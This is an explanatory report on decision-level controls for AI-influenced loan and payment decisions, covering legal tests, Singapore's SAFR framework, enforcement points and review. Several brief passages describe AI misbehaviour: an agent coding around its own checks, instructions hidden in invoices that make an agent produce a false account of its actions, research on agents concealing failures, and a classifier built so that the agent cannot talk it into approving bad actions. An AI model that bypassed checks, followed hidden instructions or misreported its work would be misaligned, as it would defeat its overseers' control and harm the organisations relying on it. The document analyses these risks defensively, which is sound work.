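# Decision-level controls for AI-influenced decisions: review, escalation, interruption and limits on overrides

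## When a decision counts as influenced by AI

Many ordinary decisions about individual cases now involve artificial intelligence. Banks use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to sort patients by urgency, and companies use software to prepare payments to suppliers. Sometimes a person makes the final choice, and sometimes nobody looks at the case until someone complains. Organisations that use AI this way often apply rules to individual decisions, known as decision-level controls. For example, a large payment needs a second approver, a refusal based on little evidence goes to a senior officer, and an unusual transfer waits until morning.

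A decision about a particular case is *AI-influenced* if an AI output could have changed its outcome, even if a person made the final choice. The output may be a score, a ranking, a summary, a draft or an action.

The test is whether the AI "could have changed" the decision, because nobody can observe what a loan officer would have decided without the score. A test of whether the AI *did* change the outcome would be impossible to settle for almost every file. Whether it *could* have done so is a fact about the workflow, which a reviewer can check by keeping the applicant and the rest of the file fixed, replacing the AI output with another that the system might plausibly have produced, and following the process to its end. If D(x, a) is the decision that the process yields on facts x with AI output a, then the AI influenced the decision if some plausible alternative output a′ gives D(x, a′)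 ≠ D(x, a). An officer who reads the whole file and agrees with a low score has still made an AI-influenced decision if a high score would have changed her decision.

This definition is broad and covers many decisions, but meeting it only makes a decision eligible for a control. Each control's own conditions, such as an amount, a low confidence score or a missing document, determine which decisions it applies to. A narrow definition is worse because it excludes decisions before anyone has asked whether they need a check.

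A decision does not count as influenced by AI when software only applies fixed rules that a person wrote in advance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards it accepts in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Software that rejects other cards is applying a choice a person already made.

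### Two running examples

The first example is a consumer loan. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model behind such a decision is usually built. Developers train it on the transaction records of past customers, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not, so that it can estimate the probability of repayment from a customer's history. The bank applies the model to new applicants and uses the probability, together with any other relevant considerations, to approve or refuse each loan.

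The step from a model's estimate to a decision is easy to overlook. Suppose an applicant asks for 8,000 euros and the model returns 91%. This leads to a refusal only because somebody at the bank set the cutoff at 93%. The cutoff is a human rule, but the bank applies it to a model's estimate, and a high enough estimate would have led to a different answer. In this example, a loan officer has the formal last word.

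The second example is an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through software tools instead of only producing text or scores. A manufacturer's agent reads incoming invoices, compares each one with the purchase order and the delivery record, and proposes a payment. Suppose it processes an invoice for 18,400 euros from a regular supplier. The invoice matches the order and the delivery record, but the bank account number is new. Depending on how the manufacturer has set it up, the agent either stops at the proposal or sends the money.

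*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which it presents as its own working vocabulary rather than an established scheme. In the invoice example, the estimate that the invoice is genuine is a prediction, "pay it" is a recommendation, the commitment to pay is a decision, and the transfer is the execution. The agent can complete all four steps within seconds, and the money may be hard to get back, whereas with the loan days may pass between steps and the bank can reopen a wrong refusal.

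### From supplying information to acting alone

AI can influence a decision in at least six ways. The table ranks them roughly by strength, judged by what a person would have to do to get a different outcome.

| Role of the AI | The loan | The supplier payment | What a person must do for a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | A summary of the applicant's account history | Invoice, order and delivery note on one screen | Decide as usual |
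| Ranks or filters | Sorts applications by score, or drops the lowest before an officer reads them | Keeps "routine" invoices off the clerk's reading list | Go looking for the cases at the bottom or off the list |
| Recommends | "Refuse", with the probability | "Pay", with a matching report | Disagree, and choose otherwise |
| Sets a default | The form opens with "refuse" already in the box | The payment run opens with the invoice ticked | Change the entry |
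| Acts unless vetoed | The refusal letter leaves at five o'clock unless the officer stops it | The transfer leaves after four hours unless the clerk stops it | Notice in time, and object |
| Acts alone | The website refuses at once | The agent sends the money | Undo it afterwards, if that is possible |

The table's order is only rough because filtering can matter much more than ranking. A ranking may have little effect if an officer reads it to the end, but a filter that removes applications before any officer sees them automatically refuses those applicants, so it belongs at the bottom of the table. Organisations can easily miss this in recruitment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI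 recruitment*. Many of the employers had described their tools as decision-support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The group was small and the ICO said only "likely", so the finding doesn't establish how common the mistake is, but it does show that an organisation's own label for a tool is weak evidence of what the tool does. *AI and Recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening and candidate ranking a textbook example of automated decision-making.

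A recommendation can also belong further down the table than its label suggests. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a firm may present an output as a recommendation while its internal process treats it as the default, and that a reviewer who disagrees may have to justify herself more fully than one who agrees. If the loan officer can accept "refuse" with one click, but has to write a paragraph and wait for her manager to approve against the score, the decision belongs in the fourth row, even though the policy document puts it in the third. Anyone classifying a decision should go by how much work each answer takes.

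### Why a human decision-maker does not remove the influence

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, traces to research from 1999 the finding that people often follow a system's suggestion even when it conflicts with their training or with other information they have. The bias is strongest when the system handles calculations or specialised data that the person feels unqualified to question. In one mammogram-reading experiment it cites, radiologists' accuracy dropped when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

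In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated people as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently went along with the tool. Frequent agreement does not by itself prove bias, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right, and the EDPS gives no figure for how often they followed a wrong rating. That missing figure matters less for deciding whether the tool influenced a decision. It did if a rating of "high" instead of "moderate" would have changed the decision, whether the officer deferred lazily or agreed after thought.

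Automation bias is one way AI can influence a decision that a human signs, but other influences would remain even if the reviewer were perfectly alert. Before a recommendation appears, the system has already selected which data to weigh and drawn intermediate inferences from them, and the officer starts from the result. Working conditions can also make it hard to depart from the system's output. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and TechDispatch records that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser who left the category unchanged under those conditions was responding sensibly to her job rather than making a mental error.

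The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements and recommends that organisations presume automation wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It adds that it is not claiming these tools meet the legal definition of automated decision-making, which varies by jurisdiction.

### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. DLA Piper described it as current law in July 2026. Read literally, "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because a company need only add a person at the end of the process.

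In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) partly closed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual lending decisions.

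The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic, and the bank could not explain it either because it generally does not have the information. Scoring that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent.

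The court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. It took the heavy reliance in this case from the German court's findings. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023), published a week after the judgment, observed that a score is not clearly a decision at all, and that the judges relied on the German court's description to conclude that it is one. A lender that treats the score as one item among ten may well fall outside the ruling.

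Britain changed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK edition of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026 and left earlier decisions under the old rules.

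The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out what makes human involvement "meaningful", though it is a consultation draft that will inform a later statutory code. Under the draft, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to alter the decision. The review has to happen in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to the person affected. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count either. Ministers can separately specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

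California narrowed its rules before finalising them. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2024) covered a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. The final rules apply only to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Faegre Drinker, a law firm, links the narrowing to broad criticism of the previous draft. The agency also deleted the references to artificial intelligence. When a commenter worried that companies would now claim exemption by calling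 their algorithms AI, CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition.

Clearwater's *CCPA's New Era* lists lending among the significant decisions that the Californian rules cover. The agency's board approved the final text in July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* gave 1 January 2026 as the expected start. The rules are in force, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions.

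Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, from 2024, comes closest to the working definition. It covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A factor is substantial if an AI system generated it, it assists in making the decision, and it is "capable of altering the outcome". Unlike the other tests, this one does not depend on how much a human did. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 while its substance was still in dispute. The 2024 wording is therefore useful as an example of a broad test, but a Colorado lender's obligations in late 2026 depend on the current statute.

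The applicant at 91% might have a conscientious loan officer who understands the model, reads the whole file and can approve against the score, but who agrees with it in nearly every case. The officer's involvement takes the decision outside California's rules, and probably outside Britain's too, depending on the weight of the profiling. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, such close agreement suggests that the decision is covered, at least where the score comes from an outside agency. The ruling does not settle what happens when a bank computes its own score. Under Colorado's 2024 wording, the score counts if it could have altered the outcome, whatever the officer did. The European, British and Californian tests do not cover the supplier invoice, because those rules protect individuals and the payee is a company, so a manufacturer that let the law define its controls would have none on the agent.

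### Hard cases

An AI tool condenses a forty-page loan file to one page and leaves out a letter in which the applicant disputes an old default. The officer reads the summary and refuses the loan. Every sentence in the summary is true and it makes no recommendation, but the officer might have approved the loan if it had mentioned the letter, so the AI influenced the decision. An omission is harder to catch than a bad recommendation because it gives the reader nothing to disagree with. The invoice has the same problem if the agent's summary lists the supplier, amount and order number but not the new bank account. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats an AI summary of a meeting as outside the British rules in most cases, since it is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. That seems right for minutes, but it would be a poor guide to summaries of case files.

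A score that only orders the queue is harder to classify. It has no influence on outcomes if officers read every application with equal care and the timing makes no difference, but real queues rarely meet both conditions. The month's lending budget may run out before the last file, or officers who know that the queue runs from strong to weak may skim the end of it. In a hospital, the order determines how soon patients are seen. The ICO gives the example of an algorithm that sorts incoming patients by urgency, and treats triage on that basis, without meaningful human involvement, as an automated decision. It helps to ask separately whether the score influenced when a case was decided and whether it influenced what was decided. If an invoice at the bottom of the agent's list incurs a late fee, the fee results from the ranking, even if the ranking had no effect on the clerk's eventual decision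 to pay.

When an official signs an AI-drafted letter unchanged, whether AI influenced the decision depends on whether she made it before or after seeing the draft. If she had already decided to refuse and asked the tool to write the letter, the AI supplied the wording, and the outcome would have been the same with any other draft. (The AI may also have supplied the reasons, which matters if the applicant appeals.) If she had not yet decided and the draft was already a refusal, the AI set a default that she accepted. The signed letter looks identical in both cases, so only a record of the sequence can distinguish them. The second kind of letter is still AI-influenced even if the official properly reviewed it. The ICO describes a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing the data behind an automated flag, and counts this as meaningful human involvement. If the flag had come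 from an AI model, the warning would satisfy the British test and still be AI-influenced, provided that the manager would not have issued it without the flag.

The last case is a recommendation that the official never opened. She would have decided the same whatever it said, so its content had no influence. It is still worth checking whether the same output affected the decision in another way, for instance by sending the file to her rather than to a more senior colleague, or by colouring its entry red in her inbox. It is also worth checking whether the system acts unless vetoed, because then the conclusion reverses. If the clerk ignores the agent's notice and the transfer leaves after four hours, the AI alone decided the payment. The log may show the same "not opened" entry when the loan officer ignores a recommendation and decides from the file, although the AI contributed nothing to that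 decision.

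## How a control on one decision differs from a risk-management commitment

A bank can promise "appropriate human oversight" of its lending model without anyone being able to say, afterwards, whether the promise required anything in the case of the applicant at 91%. A *decision-level control* is specific enough to settle that. It is a rule that applies to one decision at a time and names four things:

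- a *trigger condition*, which is an observable fact about the decision, such as an amount or a missing document
- a response, which follows when the condition holds
- an authority, meaning the person or system with the power to carry out the response
- a record that the control leaves behind

No law or standard defines the term "decision-level control." It is a working category for rules that go by different names in law, financial supervision, medicine and the design of AI agents.

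A rule qualifies as a control on one decision if an auditor could pick any past decision and tell from the file whether it met the rule's condition and whether the required response took place. A miss is a decision that met the condition but got no response, and a false alarm is one that got the response without meeting the condition. Under a commitment to "appropriate human oversight", the auditor cannot tell whether any given decision required a response, so she can never find a miss, even if the lending went badly.

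The test also needs a record of the decisions that did not trigger the control. If the log contains only the payments that the system stopped, a payment could be missing because the condition did not hold or because nobody checked.

A control can be fully auditable and still useless, such as a rule that holds every payment above ten million euros at a manufacturer whose largest invoice is 60,000 euros.

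### Three commitments rewritten

The first column below lists commitments typical of policy documents. The figures in the other columns are invented, and a real bank or manufacturer would choose its own.

| Commitment | Condition | Response | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate human oversight" of lending | The model's estimate is below the 93% cutoff by three points or less | The refusal letter waits until someone reads the full file and decides | A loan officer who may approve against the score | Estimate, cutoff, officer, time, decision |
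| "Enhanced scrutiny of high-risk payments" | The bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier register | The transfer waits until someone phones the supplier on the number already in the register | A treasury supervisor | Both account numbers, caller, time, answer |
| "AI agents operate within suitable limits" | The payment would take the agent's total to one supplier above 25,000 euros that day | The agent may prepare payments to that supplier but not send them until the next day | The payment system | Running total, limit, payments affected |

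The applicant at 91% is two points below the cutoff, which should have triggered the first control. The supplier invoice for 18,400 euros carries a new account number, so it meets the second condition. It would meet the third only if another invoice for the same amount came in that afternoon.

A commitment to "human approval" is closer to a control than a commitment to "oversight" is, but it still specifies only a response. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe approval as a step that a governance mechanism can call for. They see the main task as deciding when to ask for approval, what the reviewer sees and what her approval then allows.

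Engineers also write such rules in a form that software can apply. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample rule that escalates payments above a threshold. Each criterion specifies an identifier, the action or tool concerned, the rule type, the evaluation method and the resulting action. These fields cover the condition and the response but not who receives the escalated payment, which could then sit unreviewed in a shared inbox. For commands that delete files, the framework adds a language model's judgement to the fixed rule. This makes C(d) harder to audit, because the model might judge the same command differently on a second run, so the auditor has to rely on the verdict the system stored at the time.

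Rewriting a broad commitment as specific controls loses some coverage. If the model misreads a bank statement and returns 85%, the refusal meets none of the conditions in the table, though "appropriate human oversight" arguably covers it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) explains why such gaps are hard to avoid. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who judges in real time, and limits are enough by themselves only if they cover every relevant scenario. Engineers can achieve that for a fuel injector, but nobody has achieved it for lending. The broad commitment is therefore still useful as a duty to write controls and to revise them when they miss a bad decision.

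### Documents that govern organisations and systems

The best-known documents on AI risk address it at a higher level than the single decision. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts an organisation's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). One outcome it lists is that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. An organisation can largely achieve that outcome with a well-written policy.

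ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which it governs its use of AI. A certifier may look at individual decisions, but only as evidence about the system. The standard also calls the measures in its annex "controls", so a company can truthfully claim dozens of controls even if none applies to a particular payment.

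A more detailed framework for financial firms translates NIST's principles into 230 control objectives, according to Lowenstein Sandler. But these objectives are aims, and a bank still has to choose the amount, the approver and the response.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a control on a single decision. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Either the provider builds them in or the organisation that uses the system carries them out. Paragraph 4 requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation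 bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it "in any particular situation", and stop the system.

The Act treats assessing an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Article 14 will apply to the loan model. Paragraph 4 gives the officer the power to reverse the refusal at 91%, but it names no circumstance in which she has to consider doing so. An auditor could confirm that the override and the stop function work and that the officers understand the model. She could not tell from the first four paragraphs whether this refusal called for any of it. (Paragraph 5, which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, does attach a step to a single result.)

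These duties do not apply yet. Kaptein and his co-authors, writing in March 2026, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

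Manheim and Homewood object that the AI Act, the NIST framework and similar texts rely on "human oversight" without defining it clearly or consistently. They argue that the Act assumes oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define it. They would reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for work done afterwards or at the policy level. Their "control" is broader than a decision-level control, since it includes how a developer trains a model. The distinction is still useful to an auditor, because a bank may have an active risk committee and thorough annual reviews but no means of holding back a refusal letter.

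### A framework for the moment of action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, helped to write a framework that starts from the individual action. MAS and a group of companies published it as the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight of the companies: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. "Runtime" means the period when a system is working, as opposed to its design and testing. Earlier frameworks focused on areas such as testing and explainability. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the added question of whether a system may take a specific action in a specific context at a specific time.

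SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent's proposal travels in a structured record called the governance envelope, which contains what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out four components:

- *Agent identity* ties the proposal to an agent in the institution's register. No other evaluation starts until this check is complete.
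- The *controls repository* is the institution's rulebook. Its rules come from internal policies, regulation, product terms and the user's own instructions.
- The *disposition engine* compares the proposal with the relevant rules and selects an outcome.
- The *audit log* records every such decision, in a form that allows additions but no silent changes.

The engine has four possible outcomes. SAFR is for financial institutions, but the manufacturer could copy the design, and its invoices might then come out as follows:

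| Outcome | What happens | An invoice that might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The agent sends the money | Everything matches, including the account number |
| Observe | The agent sends the money and the system flags the payment for monitoring | Everything matches, but the supplier has been inactive for a year |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person's approval | The account number is new |
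| Deny | The payment does not go ahead | The proposal comes from an agent that is not in the register |

"Observe" is easy to misread as a pause, and its meaning varies between systems. Under SAFR, the engine selects "observe" for an action it could have denied. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), which proposes a design for governing agents across software platforms, uses "observe-only" for actions that the system records while its coverage is partial.

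The engine has to be stricter with some actions than with others. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists the white paper's five factors for deciding how strict to be: how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how severely it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring the traffic between programs, so his conclusion that SAFR depends on such monitoring also promotes Treblle's product. The 18,400 euros would be an ordinary amount for the manufacturer, but the transfer is hard to reverse and the account number is unusual, which are fair reasons to escalate it.

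SAFR is a proposal. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, an unsigned commentary, still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. It bases this guess on earlier MAS frameworks, which also began as voluntary documents. MAS was still finalising its separate guidelines on AI risk management in August 2026, when it told Singapore's parliament that they cover AI agents.

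Tan (2026), in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, reported on 9 October that MAS had released an open-source reference implementation of SAFR for the industry to experiment with. Companies have also applied the framework to routine payments, the review of documents in wealth management and the drafting of material for clients. These examples show that the design can run, but the accounts by Rajah & Tann and Fintech News Singapore give no figures for how many bad actions the checkpoint stopped or how many good ones it delayed.

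### Choosing a response and enforcing it

Suppose the engine correctly returns "escalate" for the supplier invoice, but the agent has its own login to the manufacturer's bank. Unless something between the agent and the bank enforces the verdict, the payment goes through anyway, and the log will contain a correct decision that had no effect.

Security engineers assign deciding and enforcing to separate components, a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. A contributor to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues in an opinion article that many companies have only the first, so they can score risks and detect anomalies, but the workflow continues regardless. The article offers no survey to support this, but it is plausible because a data team can add a risk score to an invoice by itself, whereas holding the transfer requires the cooperation of whoever runs the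 payment system.

An *enforcement point* is the place in a workflow where a control can hold back or change an action. The ISACA article lists four candidates: when the system retrieves data, when it calls a tool, when it assembles a response, and when it sends something out. The right one depends on the harm the control is meant to prevent. In the article's example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the assistant retrieves documents that the employee has no clearance to read. A check at retrieval keeps those documents out of the summary, so a check on the finished answer doesn't have to recognise their contents after the model has paraphrased them.

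The best place for a control on an invoice payment is the last step that every payment must pass through, such as the bank connection. For a loan refusal, it is the system that issues the letters. A warning on the loan officer's screen does not stop a refusal if another program sends the letters at a set time.

Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when the check breaks down. If the disposition engine is offline for an hour at the end of the month, either the payments wait and some suppliers get their money late, or the payments go through unchecked, which gives a fraudster a reason to crash the engine.

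The audit test does not detect a missing enforcement point. An auditor might review a thousand payments and find that the agent called the check every time it should have, but only because it had followed its instructions. She therefore also needs to ask whether the payment would have gone out if the check had not run. If so, the check is voluntary. A voluntary check may prevent plenty of mistakes, but it offers no protection in the most important case, when an agent has misunderstood its task or is following instructions that someone hid in an invoice.

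Kaptein and colleagues apply this reasoning to the usual ways of restraining an agent. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never pay a new account without approval", makes the forbidden payment less likely but doesn't prevent it. Checks inside the agent's own program have a similar weakness, because an agent that can write code could write a function that bypasses them. Removing the agent's permission to make payments does enforce a limit, but it blocks good payments as well as bad ones.

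Manheim and Homewood, by contrast, count a system prompt as a control. If a user gets around it, they say that the control has failed, not that there was no control. They classify measures by their purpose, which makes sense for someone documenting a whole AI system, but a manufacturer that wants to know whether the 18,400 euros can be sent has to go by what would physically prevent the transfer.

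SAFR can be voluntary or enforced, depending on how an institution connects it. Fintech News Singapore describes two methods. In native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each action it proposes. In the gateway model, a separate component intercepts the agent's outgoing calls to other systems. The gateway can enforce SAFR only on calls that pass through it. Native integration becomes enforced if the payment system rejects every instruction without a valid clearance.

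Even then, the agent supplies the evidence about its own actions. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a skilled attacker could plant instructions that make an agent produce a false but internally consistent account of what it did. The payment system would check every transfer and still approve the wrong ones. The obvious remedy is to take the important facts from elsewhere. For example, the payment system could read the account number from the supplier register instead of from the envelope.

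People can also bypass a checkpoint. Some customers give AI agents their bank login details, which Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, warned against in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The bank then cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following the customer's instructions. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* would require systems to disclose which actions they can intercept and which they can only watch. An organisation that drew up such a list would probably find that some of its controls can watch actions but not intercept them.

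### Harms that no single decision reveals

The main objection to working case by case is that some harms can't be seen in any single case. Part of this objection has a technical answer. Kaptein and his co-authors note that an agent can break a rule through a sequence of steps that are each harmless. Reading a customer database is fine, and so is emailing an outside address, but doing the first and then the second may leak data. In the invoice example, the agent might change the supplier's account number in the register and then pay an invoice that now matches it.

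They propose that each rule take the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step and the organisation's state, and return the probability that the next step would violate policy. Such a rule still applies to one action at a time, and it would catch the edited register. The paper reports no experiments, so how well anyone can estimate these probabilities is an open question.

Drift is harder to deal with because it is spread over thousands of separate decisions. Loring (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, warns that agents may gradually start pursuing their objectives in unintended ways without visibly failing, and that detecting this requires tracking patterns over time instead of auditing individual actions.

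Suppose, for example, that the economy has changed, and applicants with a 93% predicted chance of repaying under the loan model now repay only 88% of the time. One of them defaults. The chance of that was 7% if the model is right and 12% if it has drifted, so the default multiplies the odds of drift by only about 1.7. A reviewer will learn little more about drift by studying that file further. Among 1,000 such loans, however, we would expect about 70 defaults if the model is right, with a standard deviation of about 8, and about 120 if it has drifted. If borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, the total leaves no real doubt about whether the model has drifted.

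Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss bias. If the bank refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 20% from another, although both groups repay equally well, an officer can review any of the refusals and find correct income figures and an estimate below the cutoff. To see the unfairness, the officer would have to compare the two districts, and the applicants' files don't contain that comparison.

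Decision-level controls cannot replace monitoring of the whole, as the objection says, but monitoring cannot hold back a payment or a letter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly describes a published profile of what an agent may do and the runtime controls that keep the agent to it as "two halves of one mechanism". Outsiders need the profile to inspect the limits that the controls enforce, and nothing enforces those limits without the controls. Statistical monitoring depends on case-level controls in much the same way. Once the bank knows that 93% means 88%, it has to change how it handles the next application, perhaps by raising the cutoff or sending more files to an officer. The statistics, in turn, are compiled from the records that the controls leave.

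That material is incomplete because the bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. The bank can tell from its records that it refuses applicants from one district more often, but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, it would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, or obtain data from other lenders.

When monitoring finds a problem, the bank can turn the finding into a trigger condition. It could adopt a rule that while the drift alarm is on, an officer must read the file before any refusal goes out. An auditor can check years later whether the alarm was on at the time of a particular refusal.

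## Review: a closer look before the decision stands

A *review* is a closer look at the AI's contribution by a person or system that already has authority over the decision. For example, when the bank's drift alarm is on, a loan officer has to read every file before a refusal goes out, but the decision stays with the officer who would have signed the letter anyway. If the file goes to a senior credit manager because the loan officer may not settle it herself, the bank has transferred the decision, which is escalation, even if the manager only reads the file.

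Review helps when the person in charge could get the case right with more attention. It does little for an officer who lacks the knowledge or the mandate to decide, because more time with the file usually won't give her either.

Some arrangements combine review and escalation. In German breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The second reading is review because both readers have the same standing, while the meeting is partly escalation because it brings in someone senior.

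### Which decisions get the closer look, and when

An organisation can review every decision, the decisions that meet a trigger condition, or a random sample. Suppose the bank's model leads to 10,000 refusals a year and 200 of them are wrong.

Reviewing all 10,000 files is the only option here that fits the ICO's draft test for meaningful human involvement, which rules out spot checks. At twenty minutes a file, it would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time officers. They would find it hard to stay alert because 98 in every 100 files would contain nothing to find.

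A trigger focuses reviewers' effort, but they find only the kind of mistake it targets. With the rule for refusals near the cutoff, for instance, they would still miss the applicant whose bank statement the model misread.

A random sample of 500 files would turn up about 10 of the 200 wrong refusals, which is poor protection. But it would estimate the bank's error rate at 2%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. Because the files are chosen regardless of the trigger, the sample would also show roughly how many mistakes the trigger misses. Any bank that relies on triggered review should probably also review a small random sample.

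The timing of a review matters as much as which decisions are selected for it, because once a decision has taken effect, a review can only repair harm, not prevent it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applies this distinction in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The agent may edit files inside a project without a prior check because developers can inspect and undo those edits later, but actions that are harder to reverse are checked first. By the same logic, prior review matters more for the supplier payment than for the loan refusal.

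### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she understands when something has gone wrong and has the power to change it. They say she also needs knowledge, motivation, time and clear responsibilities. They warn most strongly about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, because everyone else then believes that a human is in control.

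To review a decision properly, a reviewer needs time, competence, authority to disagree, and information that doesn't come from the AI. Time is the easiest to check, by multiplying the number of files by the minutes each one needs. The reviewer has to understand both the subject and the AI system, since an experienced lender may not know which kinds of income the model tends to misread. Reviewers can also have formal authority to disagree but lack it in practice, as did the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

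Reviewers need information that is independent of the agent. A clerk who has only the agent's report that an invoice "matches the supplier" can check whether the report is coherent, but not whether it is true. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour or filed reports that concealed failures. It also cites a study of experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

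Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code is a classifier that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also removed the contents of files and web pages the agent had read, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. When the engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

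Independence has a price, though. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The clerk would face a similar gap if she could compare the two account numbers but not read the supplier's email about a change of bank. (The email may of course be the fraud, which is why the earlier rule has someone telephone the supplier.)

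### Catch rate and wrongful reversal rate

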